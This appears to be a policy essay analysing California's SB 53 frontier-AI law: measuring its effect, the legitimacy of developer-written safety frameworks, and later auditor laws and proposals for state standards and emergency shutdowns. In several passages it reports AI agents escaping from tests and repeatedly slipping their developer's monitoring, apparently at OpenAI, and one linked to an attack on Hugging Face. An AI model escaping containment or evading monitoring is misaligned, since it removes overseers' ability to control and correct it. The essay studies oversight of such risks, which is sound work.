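The meat inspectors' experience suggests that officials need someone with the expertise to see what a firm's plan omits, as well as someone to check whether the firm followed it. For food plants, the usual objection is cost. Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance but the United States did not, which Coglianese and Lazer attribute to the American agency's lack of resources. That objection is weaker when a law covers only a few companies, although experts on frontier AI are scarcer and more expensive than food inspectors.

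### Rare catastrophes leave little to measure

The biggest difference between SB 53 and the older laws is that SB 53 will rarely produce results anyone can count. The water study covered nearly 64,000 health violations over twelve years, yet its main result weakened when the researchers excluded fewer than a tenth of the suppliers. SB 53 covers only a handful of companies and is meant to prevent events that may never happen.

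Suppose, to use invented figures, that the law halves the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would then rise from about 82 per cent to 90 per cent. Because a decade without one would be likely either way, Californians would learn very little from it about whether the law had worked. A single catastrophe would not prove that the law had failed either, since one could happen even at the lower risk.

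This problem also arises in oil, chemicals and other dangerous industries. The National Academies note that rules against rare disasters are inherently hard to evaluate and often come under scrutiny only after an accident. The Regulatory Review reports growing interest in rules that make high-hazard firms set up systems to manage their own risks. These industries are a closer match for AI than restaurants are because the disasters they guard against are rare, but that rarity also means they offer less evidence that planning works.

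Researchers could get around the problem by studying near misses, such as agents escaping from a test. These may be common enough for this, judging by the number that California alleges at OpenAI, but SB 53 requires developers to report few of them. Broader reports would also need careful interpretation, because a high count could mean either that a company's models are dangerous or that its monitoring catches escapes that a careless company would miss.

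Researchers could also measure developers' conduct instead of harm, by recording how many weeks of testing each model receives, how often outsiders get early access and how often a developer delays a release. Improvement at companies covered by the law, but not at comparable companies outside it, would be evidence that the law had changed conduct. But SB 53 applies its main duties to nearly all of the largest developers at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Smaller developers differ too much in money and staff, and foreign ones that do business in California may be covered too. Even if the law did lead to more testing, whether that testing prevented any catastrophes would remain a matter of judgement.

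### What disclosure can do for later laws

Disclosure can be worth requiring even if no company behaves better at first. Bennear could study planning laws only because a separate federal programme, the Toxics Release Inventory, made plants report their toxic releases every year. Those reports let her compare plants in different states and test whether the planning laws worked, and they would have been useful for this even if reporting had not itself reduced pollution.

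AI frameworks could serve future legislators in a similar way. If one developer publishes a demanding test and carries it out, its rivals will find it harder to claim that such a test is impossible. If a test gives ambiguous results, as Anthropic's did for biological risks, legislators can avoid writing it into law. Published frameworks also record what companies once thought necessary, which makes later changes easier to notice. Anyone can compare the two versions of xAI's framework and see that it removed its numerical limits. The best argument for SB 53 as a first step is that even a law without a safety standard can be useful, because a few years of disclosures could help the state choose a better standard than it could write today.

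Disclosure can work only if the records contain the right information. The Toxics Release Inventory collected figures on the quantities of chemicals released by thousands of plants, which researchers could add up and compare. SB 53 mostly collects descriptions in each company's own words, and keeps some of them confidential. More years of reporting will not necessarily fix this. The Transparency Policy Project found that the water reports had improved little in scope, quality or use over the years, despite expert advice.

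The evidence may also arrive too late. Bennear and Olmstead published their Massachusetts results ten years after the first year covered by the water reports, and the national study came out fifteen years after that. The finding on restaurant grades stood for sixteen years before Ho and colleagues corrected it. Water treatment changes slowly enough for a law to benefit from such late research. But if California waits as long for evidence about AI, the models that developers describe in their first frameworks will be long obsolete.

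## Does the law make a developer's framework legitimate?

Even good results would not show that AI developers should be the ones to write the rules. A company might test its models carefully and still have no right to decide how much danger other people should live with.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, separate two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it has that right. Legislators appealed partly to belief when they wrote in SB 53's findings that greater transparency could advance "public trust" (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But people can trust a bad framework or distrust a good one, so the rest of this section is about the normative sense.

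A legitimate rule gives people a reason to comply whether or not they think the rule is good, which Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason to follow even a rule she finds silly. Legitimacy is also a lower standard than justice. If people accepted only perfectly just institutions, they would agree on none and would have no institutions for making anything more just.

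A safety framework governs the company and gives the public no orders, but the public has to live with the risk the company accepts. Buchanan and Keohane's definition of legitimacy still applies, because it requires an institution to give the people it affects a reason at least not to interfere with it. For SB 53, the question is whether people who would have chosen a stricter limit have a reason to treat the company's choice as settled.

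### The statute, the framework and the risk

Suppose a legislature lets each trucking company set its own speed limit, as long as the company publishes the limit and keeps to it. One company chooses 100 miles per hour because it considers faster deliveries worth the extra deaths. The law may well be legitimate, since elected representatives passed it properly, and the state can fairly fine the company if its trucks go 110. But the law gives other drivers no reason to accept a limit of 100, let alone the company's view that faster deliveries are worth the extra deaths.

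SB 53 has the same three layers: a statute, a framework that a company writes under it, and a judgement within the framework about how much risk is acceptable. The developer has a good reason to follow its framework, because the law requires it and the company made the promises itself, but that reason does not apply to the people who bear the risk.

Legislators did not endorse the frameworks by passing the law. They voted in September 2025, three months before Anthropic published its binding framework and eight months before OpenAI published its own. They knew about the companies' earlier voluntary policies but considered some developers' reporting inadequate.

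A company's judgement about how much risk to accept can lack legitimacy even when the rest of its framework is excellent. The company could design superb tests for biological weapons risk and then accept a chance of disaster that most people would reject. If it happened to choose a limit that most people would accept, the quality of the limit would give them a reason to go along with it, but the company would still have had no particular right to set it.

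### Voice, procedure and results

Political scientists often judge a system of rule-making by its inputs and outputs. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in the 1990s, distinguished legitimacy that comes from people's participation (input) from legitimacy that comes from solving their problems (output). Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput", the quality of what happens in between, such as whether the procedure is open, accountable and fair. These tests give different results for the three layers:

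| | The statute | The framework | The judgement about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Elected legislators, lobbied by supporters and opponents | The developer and anyone it chooses to consult | The developer's executives, boards or committees |
| Throughput | Public drafts, recorded votes and a Governor who can veto | Publication, a yearly review and reasons for material changes | No duty to state a limit or defend it |
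| Output | Too early to know | Depends on what the developer promised | Hard to measure, because catastrophes are rare |

Outsiders influenced the statute. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), and trade groups won many of the changes they wanted. Californians can also look up the Senate's final roll-call vote in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), but they have no such record of who inside a company supported or opposed its framework.

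SB 53 comes closest to public consultation in the Department of Technology's review of how the law defines a frontier developer. The department must consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The law doesn't require anyone to seek views on what the frameworks contain.

SB 53 also removes one way residents might have gained a say. According to the text in AGORA, it overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, cannot set a stricter standard. There is a sensible case for avoiding a different safety code in each city, but legislators did not give any state body the power to set a standard instead.

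The law does best on throughput, meaning the quality of its procedures. But Schmidt argued that while bad procedure can undermine both participation and good results, good procedure cannot make up for the lack of either. Good results can sometimes make up for a lack of participation. For example, many people accept that unelected central bankers set interest rates because the public can watch inflation and judge whether the bankers are doing their job. Developers cannot yet rely on this argument because there is little evidence on whether their frameworks prevent disasters.

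### Rule-makers whom nobody elected

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which make rules for people who cannot vote them out. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critique of that standard, describes the problem behind it. According to the literature it surveys, international institutions have gained power faster than anyone has justified it, and the consent of states is not enough to justify it. Bernstein (2015), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non state global governance*, notes that other scholars have raised similar worries about private and mixed public-private rule-making. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public.

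Buchanan and Keohane's standard of legitimacy is hard to apply to SB 53. It does not require full democracy, because there is no world electorate. California has an electorate, so a developer there should not get the same allowance. But an engineered pathogen would spread beyond the state, putting people at risk in places like Lagos who cannot vote in California. Even a strict state law would give them no say. The standard is therefore most useful as a minimum, and as a reminder to consider people outside California.

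Buchanan and Keohane's standard for legitimacy begins with the consent of democratic governments, which they normally consider necessary but never sufficient. SB 53 has that consent, and the Legislature can withdraw it. Buchanan and Keohane add three substantive tests.

To be minimally morally acceptable, an institution must not persist in serious injustice, such as violating people's right to physical security. Nothing in the published frameworks plainly fails this test. But a company that knowingly accepted a high chance of mass death would fail it, no matter how openly it made that decision.

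**Comparative benefit.** An institution must provide something people could not otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if they could switch to a much better alternative without excessive difficulty or expense. SB 53 probably passes this test compared with having no law, since it makes developers publish and keep promises that were once voluntary. Whether it passes compared with a law that sets state standards is harder to say, because that depends on whether the state could write good ones.

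An institution lacks integrity, and loses legitimacy, if its conduct differs greatly from its stated procedures. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the United Nations programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food. More than half of the companies involved paid kickbacks or illegal surcharges, and UN bodies failed to follow their own rules. Of the criteria for legitimacy, SB 53 does the most to support integrity, because it makes it illegal for a large developer not to follow its own framework. If California's allegations against OpenAI are true, the company has an integrity problem, because it assured the public that it constantly monitored its agents while it repeatedly lost control of them.

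For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these tests it meets and the better it meets them. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it meets them. This leads to Buchanan and Keohane's most useful point for SB 53, that holding someone accountable requires a standard, information about whether the person met it, and a way to impose a penalty. SB 53 provides some of each, but developers mostly set their own standards.

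An institution can be very accountable in this narrow way and still answer to the wrong people. The World Bank, they point out, was highly accountable to its largest donors but much less so to the people its decisions affected. They therefore ask for broader accountability, in which outsiders can challenge the standard itself and the institution must be able to revise it. Under SB 53, outsiders can complain about a weak standard, but the developer has no duty to answer them.

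Buchanan and Keohane also explain why transparency alone is inadequate. Information helps only if people can get it at reasonable cost and in a form they can understand, and if it reaches those who have the power to act and want to use it. The frameworks are free to read, but comparing them takes an expert. Developers send their summaries of risk from internal use to Cal OES confidentially, and no official has the job of deciding whether a framework is strict enough.

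### The case for leaving the content to developers

Elected lawmakers chose this arrangement after a long public argument. They first passed a stricter bill, which the Governor vetoed, and then settled on a weaker one. Voters can remove them for that choice, and a later Legislature can change the law. Legislatures all delegate technical decisions because their members cannot write every rule themselves. SB 53 is therefore not illegitimate merely because it is weaker than some people wanted.

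This defence of the statute is convincing, but it gets weaker further down the chain of delegation. Buchanan and Keohane warn that such a chain can become so long that the public's influence is "merely nominal". They had civil servants in mind, who at least work for the public, whereas SB 53's chain ends with a company that has a financial interest in what it decides.

American courts have sometimes objected to giving private firms public power. Braithwaite (1982) recalls in *Enforced Self-Regulation* that the Supreme Court struck down a law in 1936 that let coal producers fix prices and miners' wages and hours. Much of the hostility to such laws comes from the unfairness of letting companies regulate their competitors. SB 53 avoids that unfairness because each developer writes rules only for itself. But the people exposed to a developer's models are not its competitors, and their complaint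 is different.

Publication lets outsiders press that complaint. Buchanan and Keohane describe how this can work even when insiders know far more than anyone else. An employee, an outside tester and a journalist may each hold one piece of damaging information. The company does not know what each of them has or when somebody will combine it, so it has a reason to behave well all the time. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex shows that a small group with no legal powers can compare a company's promises with its conduct and demand an explanation.

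This is a better argument for SB 53 than the hope that ordinary Californians will read safety frameworks. But a critic can only embarrass a developer, not overrule it. If someone argues in a newspaper that one afternoon of testing is too short, the developer doesn't have to change anything. Buchanan and Keohane suggest borrowing from the procedure in which government agencies publish a draft rule and invite comments before deciding. SB 53 has no similar procedure for frameworks.

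Fixing standards too soon is also a danger. Bommasani and colleagues argued that early decisions about a technology can shape it for decades. Braithwaite saw the same danger in ordinary regulation, since rules written in 1982 tend to freeze safety methods as they stood that year. Executives at leading drug companies told him that federal rules sometimes forced them to use second-best techniques.

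That is a strong objection to detailed rules about methods, but a weaker one to the state choosing how much protection people should have. In Braithwaite's example, a legislature could tell mine inspectors to approve safety rules so as to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year, and leave each company to work out how. Californian legislators could not copy this directly, because they cannot count AI catastrophes each year as inspectors count mining deaths. They would have to define protection by what a model can do or how strong its safeguards are, and the tests for both are still poor. The argument about timing therefore has some force even against a general standard.

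The last argument is that developers know their models best, and Braithwaite's interviews support it. At one Australian drug factory, the company's compliance team inspected twice a year without warning, usually sending three people for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew when to expect the visit. Braithwaite also thought that companies would be more committed to rules they had written themselves. One executive told him that if his company fudged its research results, catching it was the health department's job.

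Knowing how likely an accident is does not entitle anyone to decide how much risk other people should bear. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent were optimistic or excited. A biologist at an AI company can tell both groups how well a model answers questions about pathogens, but has no special authority to decide which group's attitude to risk should prevail.

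Facts and values are hard to separate in practice. A company that decides how much help to a novice counts as "substantial" is making both a technical and a moral judgement. This is a good reason to involve the company in the decision, but not to let it decide alone.

### Braithwaite's missing step

Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, wanted companies to write their own rules but did not trust them to do it alone. Under his model, called enforced self-regulation, the government requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances. Citizens' groups and other interested parties comment on the draft. A regulator then checks the rules against minimum standards set by the legislature and either approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. Breaking an approved rule is an offence.

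Each company also has an internal compliance group to enforce the rules, and government inspectors spend most of their time checking that the group is independent and tough. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator or face prosecution.

| | Enforced self-regulation | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The company | The company |
| Minimum standards | The legislature sets them | The legislature sets the topics |
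| Public comment on drafts | Yes | No |
| Approval | The regulator approves the rules or returns them | None |
| Internal enforcement | An independent compliance group, which inspectors audit | Governance practices that the company chooses |
| If managers overrule safety staff | The compliance director must report an unrectified violation | Certain employees may report a violation or a serious danger |
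| If the company breaks its rules | Punishment by law | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 keeps the beginning and end of Braithwaite's model but omits most of the middle, including government approval of a company's rules. That approval matters for legitimacy because Braithwaite relied on it to answer the charge of "industrial absolutism", a phrase he took from Justice Louis Brandeis, who feared that large corporations would have the power of governments without the checks on it. Braithwaite replied that companies already have internal rules, and his model would make them "subject to veto by a democratically constituted government". Defenders of SB 53 cannot give the same reply, because the state has no veto over a developer's framework.

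Braithwaite expected people to object that approving so many sets of rules would cost too much. Coal-mining companies already had to submit plans for roof support and ventilation, and officials told him that most approvals took a couple of person-days. An innovative plan could take up to thirty. AI frameworks would be more like the innovative plans, but very few frameworks exist. Reviewing ten of them at thirty days each would take 300 person-days, or between one and two years of work for one official. If each took ten times as long as an innovative mining plan, a dozen or so officials could review them all in a year. Finding people with the right expertise would be harder than paying them.

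Approval also has weaknesses. Braithwaite admitted that companies' lawyers would study their rules more closely than any official, and would slip in provisions that the regulator did not fully understand. Public participation can slow approval. He noted that in 1973 the government took an average of six months to approve a permit to build a nuclear plant when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full rights to intervene. A similar delay could make an AI framework obsolete before the regulator approved it.

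But participation can also catch bad decisions. Mine-safety officials told Braithwaite that protests by local miners, who had to work under the roofs, had made the agency reverse its approval of roof plans. The process gave the miners a chance to object. Braithwaite also thought that some limits should be the same for every company. He argued that the maximum amount of coal dust in a mine should be set nationally, and that a mine that could not meet it should close.

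Braithwaite based much of his case on interviews in a few industries, and he presented the model as an idea to test rather than a finished law. His argument shows that someone can fully accept SB 53's reliance on companies' expertise and still want an official to read the rules before they take effect, though it does not prove that a Californian agency would approve good frameworks.

### The case against

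Critics of SB 53 can object that a company writes the framework it has to obey and can weaken it without anyone's permission. On this view, the company deserves little credit for complying, just as a driver would deserve little credit for obeying a speed limit that she set herself and raised whenever she was late.

Developers can rightly answer that they need to change their rules quickly when they learn something new, and Braithwaite counted speed among the main advantages of company-written rules. But speed does not require sole control, because a law could let companies tighten a safeguard at once and still give someone else a say before they loosen it.

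The people exposed to the risk have no say in the developer's framework. People who drive cars or run chemical plants also impose risks on strangers without a vote, but they mostly do so under limits that a public body has set, such as speed limits and pollution permits, and their victims can sue. SB 53 leaves victims their existing right to sue, which is an important protection, but that right is worth much less in a catastrophe, when many of the victims may be dead and the damage may be more than the company can pay.

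SB 53 may also make a company's choices look more official than they are. Braithwaite saw an advantage in the fact that a rule that a company writes and the state enforces has the legitimacy of both. The economist Thomas Schelling had observed that managers struggle to make workers wear safety helmets until they can say that the government requires it. An AI company's safety team may benefit in the same way, because it can now tell an engineer who wants to skip a promised test that the law requires it.

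Outside the company, the same legal backing can add to the false sense of security described earlier, because customers may assume that an official judged a framework's safeguards, as an official would in Braithwaite's model.

### When courts defer to a company's own rules

Customers might take a company's paperwork as proof of good conduct, and the sociologist Lauren Edelman found that judges can too. Her theory of "legal endogeneity" holds that companies help create the meaning of the laws that regulate them.

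The process begins with a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not tell employers exactly how to prevent it. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. As these spread, lawyers and managers came to see them as the normal way to comply. Judges then began to treat these measures as a sign that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked.

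*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this on a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. The study recorded whether judges mentioned an employer's policies and procedures, whether they considered them relevant, and whether they inferred from the policies that there had been no discrimination, without examining how good the policies were. The study calls this last step deference, and found that it became more common over time. Judges deferred more often when they had to infer an employer's intentions than in cases about a hostile workplace, where the Supreme Court had actually made such policies relevant.

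Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) found in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred to their policies in this way. The pattern was stronger in opinions by liberal judges, who were otherwise more sympathetic to employees. The researchers suggest that judges short of time use the policies as a mental shortcut.

Deference to an employer's policies may not have caused a ruling in its favour, because a judge may decide first and mention the policies afterwards as support. Opinions also leave out the many disputes that settle. Some policies did help. Earlier research that Krieger and colleagues discuss found that agreements holding employers accountable for specific hiring or promotion goals brought more women and minorities into management. Diversity training and networking programmes did little.

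Unlike the Civil Rights Act, SB 53 makes the framework part of the legal duty, so a judge who asks whether a developer followed its framework is applying the statute, not mistaking company policy for law. The danger of that mistake arises in other cases, such as a negligence claim by victims or a public nuisance claim by the state, where a court must decide whether the developer was careful enough.

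In the earlier example, developer B tested its model for one afternoon before releasing it, and a group then used the model to make a pathogen. If the victims' families sued, B would tell the court that it had published a framework under SB 53 and followed it in full. The law would not give B immunity, but the judge would have few other standards to apply. The judge would also have to decide whether more testing would have revealed the danger, which is as hard to observe as an employer's intentions. Edelman's research suggests that some judges in this position would rely on the framework.

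Courts don't have to defer to a developer's framework. If a framework called for only an afternoon of testing, a judge could ask what that testing could detect and compare it with what other developers did. A framework can also be used against the company that wrote it, much as California cites OpenAI's internal policies in its lawsuit. Whether frameworks raise or lower the standard of care will depend on how closely courts examine them, and no court has yet had to do so.

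### Is it acceptable for now?

Many of SB 53's supporters defend it as a beginning. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, and stressed the lack of a comprehensive federal framework. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe requirements that companies can "fill in as they establish best practices". On this view, the state doesn't yet know enough to set good standards, disclosure will help it learn, and in the meantime it is better to hold companies to their own promises than to nothing.

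Buchanan and Keohane would probably have some sympathy for this. They offer their standard only "for the time being", and allow that a flawed institution can be legitimate if it has the will and resources to improve and the alternatives are worse. An interim arrangement therefore needs a date for deciding what comes next, a state that is becoming better able to decide, and a way to put the decision into effect.

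The annual reports that SB 53 requires from 2027 will cover the law's definitions, safety incidents and whistleblowers' warnings. But no official has to consider whether developers have set their thresholds in the right place or whether their safeguards are strong enough.

The law could set a date by which the state must either adopt standards or explain publicly why it still cannot. The existing duties would stay in force in the meantime. This would be better than having the whole law expire on a certain date, because if legislators then failed to agree, developers would no longer have to keep even their own promises.

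The law does little to help the state judge developers' frameworks. It gives officials reports to read but no power to inspect a developer's tests, and it creates no body of experts to study the frameworks. CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, might help independent researchers if the state funds it. The specialists the Attorney General plans to hire will help him enforce the law, but enforcement takes different skills from judging whether a framework is safe enough.

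The Legislature can replace the present arrangement at any time by passing another law, but the history of SB 1047 shows that this takes majorities in both houses and either the Governor's agreement or enough votes to override a veto. Developers who prefer the present arrangement only have to block a new law. The longer they work under their own frameworks, the more easily they can argue that a state standard would disrupt an established system, so a temporary measure could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

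The defence of SB 53 as an interim measure was strongest in September 2025, when no law was in force and legislators had little information from which to write a stricter one. It weakens as information accumulates. Buchanan and Keohane observe that when an institution could improve substantially and does not, people may fairly conclude that those in charge are incompetent or not serious about its goals. Legislators could still answer that charge in late 2026, because the first annual reports under SB 53 were not yet due. That will be harder if several years of reports arrive and no official has yet had to say how much risk is too much.

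## What would it take for the state to set or check the content?

SB 53 makes each developer responsible for deciding what its safety framework says. California could take over some of that responsibility by having outsiders check the company's work or by setting standards that every developer must meet. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about who may do the checking. Two months later, his administration recommended mandatory checks against state standards, which would require new legislation.

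### Two laws about auditors

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state credential independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that assess AI systems for risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, and the state credential is optional for auditors.

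Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company during the previous 12 months. A check on whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably count as a covered audit, because state law requires developers to follow their frameworks. A California Senate analysis of an earlier version of the bill listed industry associations, including TechCA, among its opponents.

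Developers may want an audit even though nobody requires one, because one of the two laws, according to Mondaq, provides that an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm. But a judge could take a clean audit as proof that the developer took care, much as the judges in Edelman's research relied on employers' policies.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write two sets of standards for auditors to apply. The minimum standards would have covered compliance with California law, and the advanced standards would have covered safety practices well beyond it. Under the law that Newsom signed, the Government Operations Agency instead sets criteria for the verification organizations themselves, and the state has not yet decided how safe a model must be.

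In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, Governor Newsom told the agency to publish its criteria under SB 813 by 1 May 2027, ahead of the original deadline, which CalMatters gives as 1 January 2028. The order also set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for work that appears to be AB 1405's registry. Private auditors still don't have to register until 2029, because a governor can't bring forward a duty that a statute places on them.

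Illinois has already passed a law, SB 315, that requires annual audits from 2028. California's legislators cut an audit requirement from SB 53 that would have started in 2030.

### What an auditor can conclude

A financial audit is useful because the company does not write the accounting rules. If a company could choose to count a sale as income as soon as a customer asked about the price, an auditor could confirm that it had followed this rule every time, but investors would still know very little about its income. An audit of a developer against its own framework has the same weakness, because the developer writes the rules it is checked against.

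In the earlier example, developer B promised to have two biologists question its model for an afternoon. Developer A promised three demanding tests and skipped one. An auditor with access to both companies could read the test logs, interview the biologists and check that B had tested the model it released. It could also discover A's missing test, perhaps before anyone outside the company knew. But if B had kept its promise, the auditor would have to give B a clean report and A a bad one.

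An auditor could also object when a promise is too vague to check, as the clause cut from SB 53 would have required. That might push companies to word their frameworks more clearly, but a company could do so by making its framework less demanding.

The verification organizations under SB 813 could do more than check compliance. Newsom's order describes them as reviewing models for safety risks and recommending how to address them. One might tell B that an afternoon is far too short. B could ignore the advice, since it does not have to hire the organization.

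The order asked the Government Operations Agency to consider a stronger arrangement, in which outsiders would verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments under standards that a verification organization had found adequate. An auditor could then reject B's plan as too weak. But another private body would decide what was adequate in place of the developer, and the developer might be paying that body.

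### State standards and licensed verifiers

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes a larger role for the state than either auditing law does. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its main recommendation, which is that the state should set baseline standards and companies should have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and Newsom released the report on 18 November.

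The standards would cover safety, security and transparency, and refer to existing national and international standards. Licensed verification organizations would turn them into test procedures. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency, these verifiers would assess developers continuously, with enough access to their models to do so, and give state regulators unredacted findings. That access would fill a gap in the Working Group's 2025 proposals, which included legal protection for outside researchers but no way for them to reach unreleased models.

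Suppose the state required that a model, with its safeguards on, not give someone with basic training in biology substantial help in making a known pathogen. A verifier might test this by having ten biologists question the model for three weeks, using every trick they knew to get around the safeguards. The developer would still choose which safeguards to build. B could no longer pass by promising less, because B would write neither the requirement nor the test.

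Someone in state government would have to decide how much help is "substantial", and the science for deciding that is still poor. If officials wrote only that safeguards must be "appropriate", the verifiers would set the standard. Whether the state or companies determine the content therefore depends on how specific the standards are, and the Legislature and the agency have yet to write them.

It is also unclear how many companies the standards would cover. Newsom's office refers to all AI companies, while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, welcomed a recommendation to count any company that spends heavily on AI research as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. This would close a gap in SB 53, which exempts a start-up from most of its requirements if it trains a frontier model with billions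 of dollars from investors but has little revenue.

### Incident reports and emergency shutdowns

Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and report more kinds of incident, according to CalMatters. The state would learn sooner about events such as July's attack on Hugging Face. The shorter deadline would not have helped anyone stop that attack, because OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only after Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion. The state can act in time only if the developer, through its own monitoring, or a verifier inside the company notices the danger as it develops.

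The report also recommends letting state officials order an emergency shutdown. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate.

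Under the "least restrictive" rule, if agents escaped during a test, officials might only need to make the company disconnect the test machines, while hospitals and businesses kept using other copies of the same model. CalMatters reports that the state would use the power when a company refused to act. Most developers would presumably shut down a model themselves if they agreed it was about to cause a catastrophe, so the power matters mainly when the company and the state disagree about the evidence.

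The state would then need information from sources besides the company, and the verifiers' unredacted findings would help. Officials might still have only hours to judge a danger that specialists had argued about for months. A mistaken order could interrupt services that many people rely on, but a long delay could make the power useless. Letting a court review the order afterwards is a sensible compromise, because a developer can recover from a short interruption more easily than the public can recover from an engineered pandemic.

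Like the shutdown duty in SB 1047, an order would not reach copies of a model that other people had already downloaded.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

One of the report's proposals would let the state cap the development and use of systems that undergo recursive self-improvement, which Newsom's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.

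The worry is that a model could improve its successor faster than people could test either. A month-long set of safety tests would be little use if the company had a new model every week. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) also asks California to prepare for this, although it otherwise defends SB 53's approach.

Any cap would have to limit something measurable. Computing is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a rough guide to how much research improves AI, as it is to a model's danger. A company could use a vast amount of computing to have AI agents look for minor programming errors, and very little for the one experiment that led to a much more capable model. A limit on all AI-assisted research would hold back both. That is a good reason to collect the disclosures before choosing a cap. AVERI wants verifiers to make monitoring progress towards recursive self-improvement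 their first priority.

The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) reproduces the first reaction of Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who called the proposal a ban. Newsom's office describes a power to impose a cap, which is narrower than a ban because the state could leave the power unused or set a high limit.

### What returns from SB 1047

In September, CalMatters pointed out that Newsom was asking his agencies to study some of the measures he had vetoed two years earlier. The November recommendations include several of those measures, some in a stronger form.

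| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care, as courts interpreted it | Minimum standards that the state sets in advance |
| Outside checks | A yearly audit by a firm that the developer hires | Continuing assessment by licensed verifiers, whom the state might assign |
| What the state sees | The full audit report, if the Attorney General asks | The verifiers' unredacted findings |
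| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down its models | The developer must prove that it can, and officials can order it to |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 48 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Contractors and former employees join those already protected |
| AI that builds AI | No specific limit | Disclosure of the computing used, and a power to impose limits |

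Outside audits, the ability to shut down a model, quick incident reports and protection for contractors all carry over from SB 1047. The state-written standards, immediate shutdown orders and limits on AI-driven research are new. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have needed a court order to make a company stop.

State regulators would also learn more from outside checks than they would have under SB 1047. According to a summary on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, that bill would have had the developer keep the full audit report and give the Attorney General access on request. Under the new proposal, officials would get information from the checks even if they didn't know to ask for it.

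Newsom's summary of the recommendations does not mention a general duty of reasonable care. State standards would give developers the certainty that OpenAI said SB 1047 lacked, since a company could find out before release whether its tests were enough. But a standard written in 2027 could become outdated, because it would stay the same until an official revised it, while a court applying reasonable care in 2029 could consider what a sensible developer did that year. SB 1047 also barred release if an unreasonable risk remained, and the state would have to write a similar bar into its standards for verifiers' findings to stop a release.

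### Auditors who need their clients

AI evaluators have their own doubts about auditors' independence. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them. METR depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could turn to another evaluator. An auditor may respond to this pressure without writing anything false, for example by softening a summary or postponing an awkward test.

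Bauer-Kahan, a legislator, makes the same point in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), noting that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess. AB 1405 bars audits where a financial interest would be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity, but it presumably does not count an ordinary audit fee, since that would rule out almost all paid audits.

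For outside evaluators, access can be as much of a problem as money. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, and that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive company information, and disputed that staff were afraid to speak. The public evidence does not settle who is right. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and a dispute like this may make employees more cautious.

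The November report recommends that the state license verifiers and revoke the licence of any that lack independence or expertise. This would stop the worst conduct but do less about subtle pressure to please whoever pays for a verifier's report, because a regulator can hardly prove that the verifier would have been harsher if someone else had paid.

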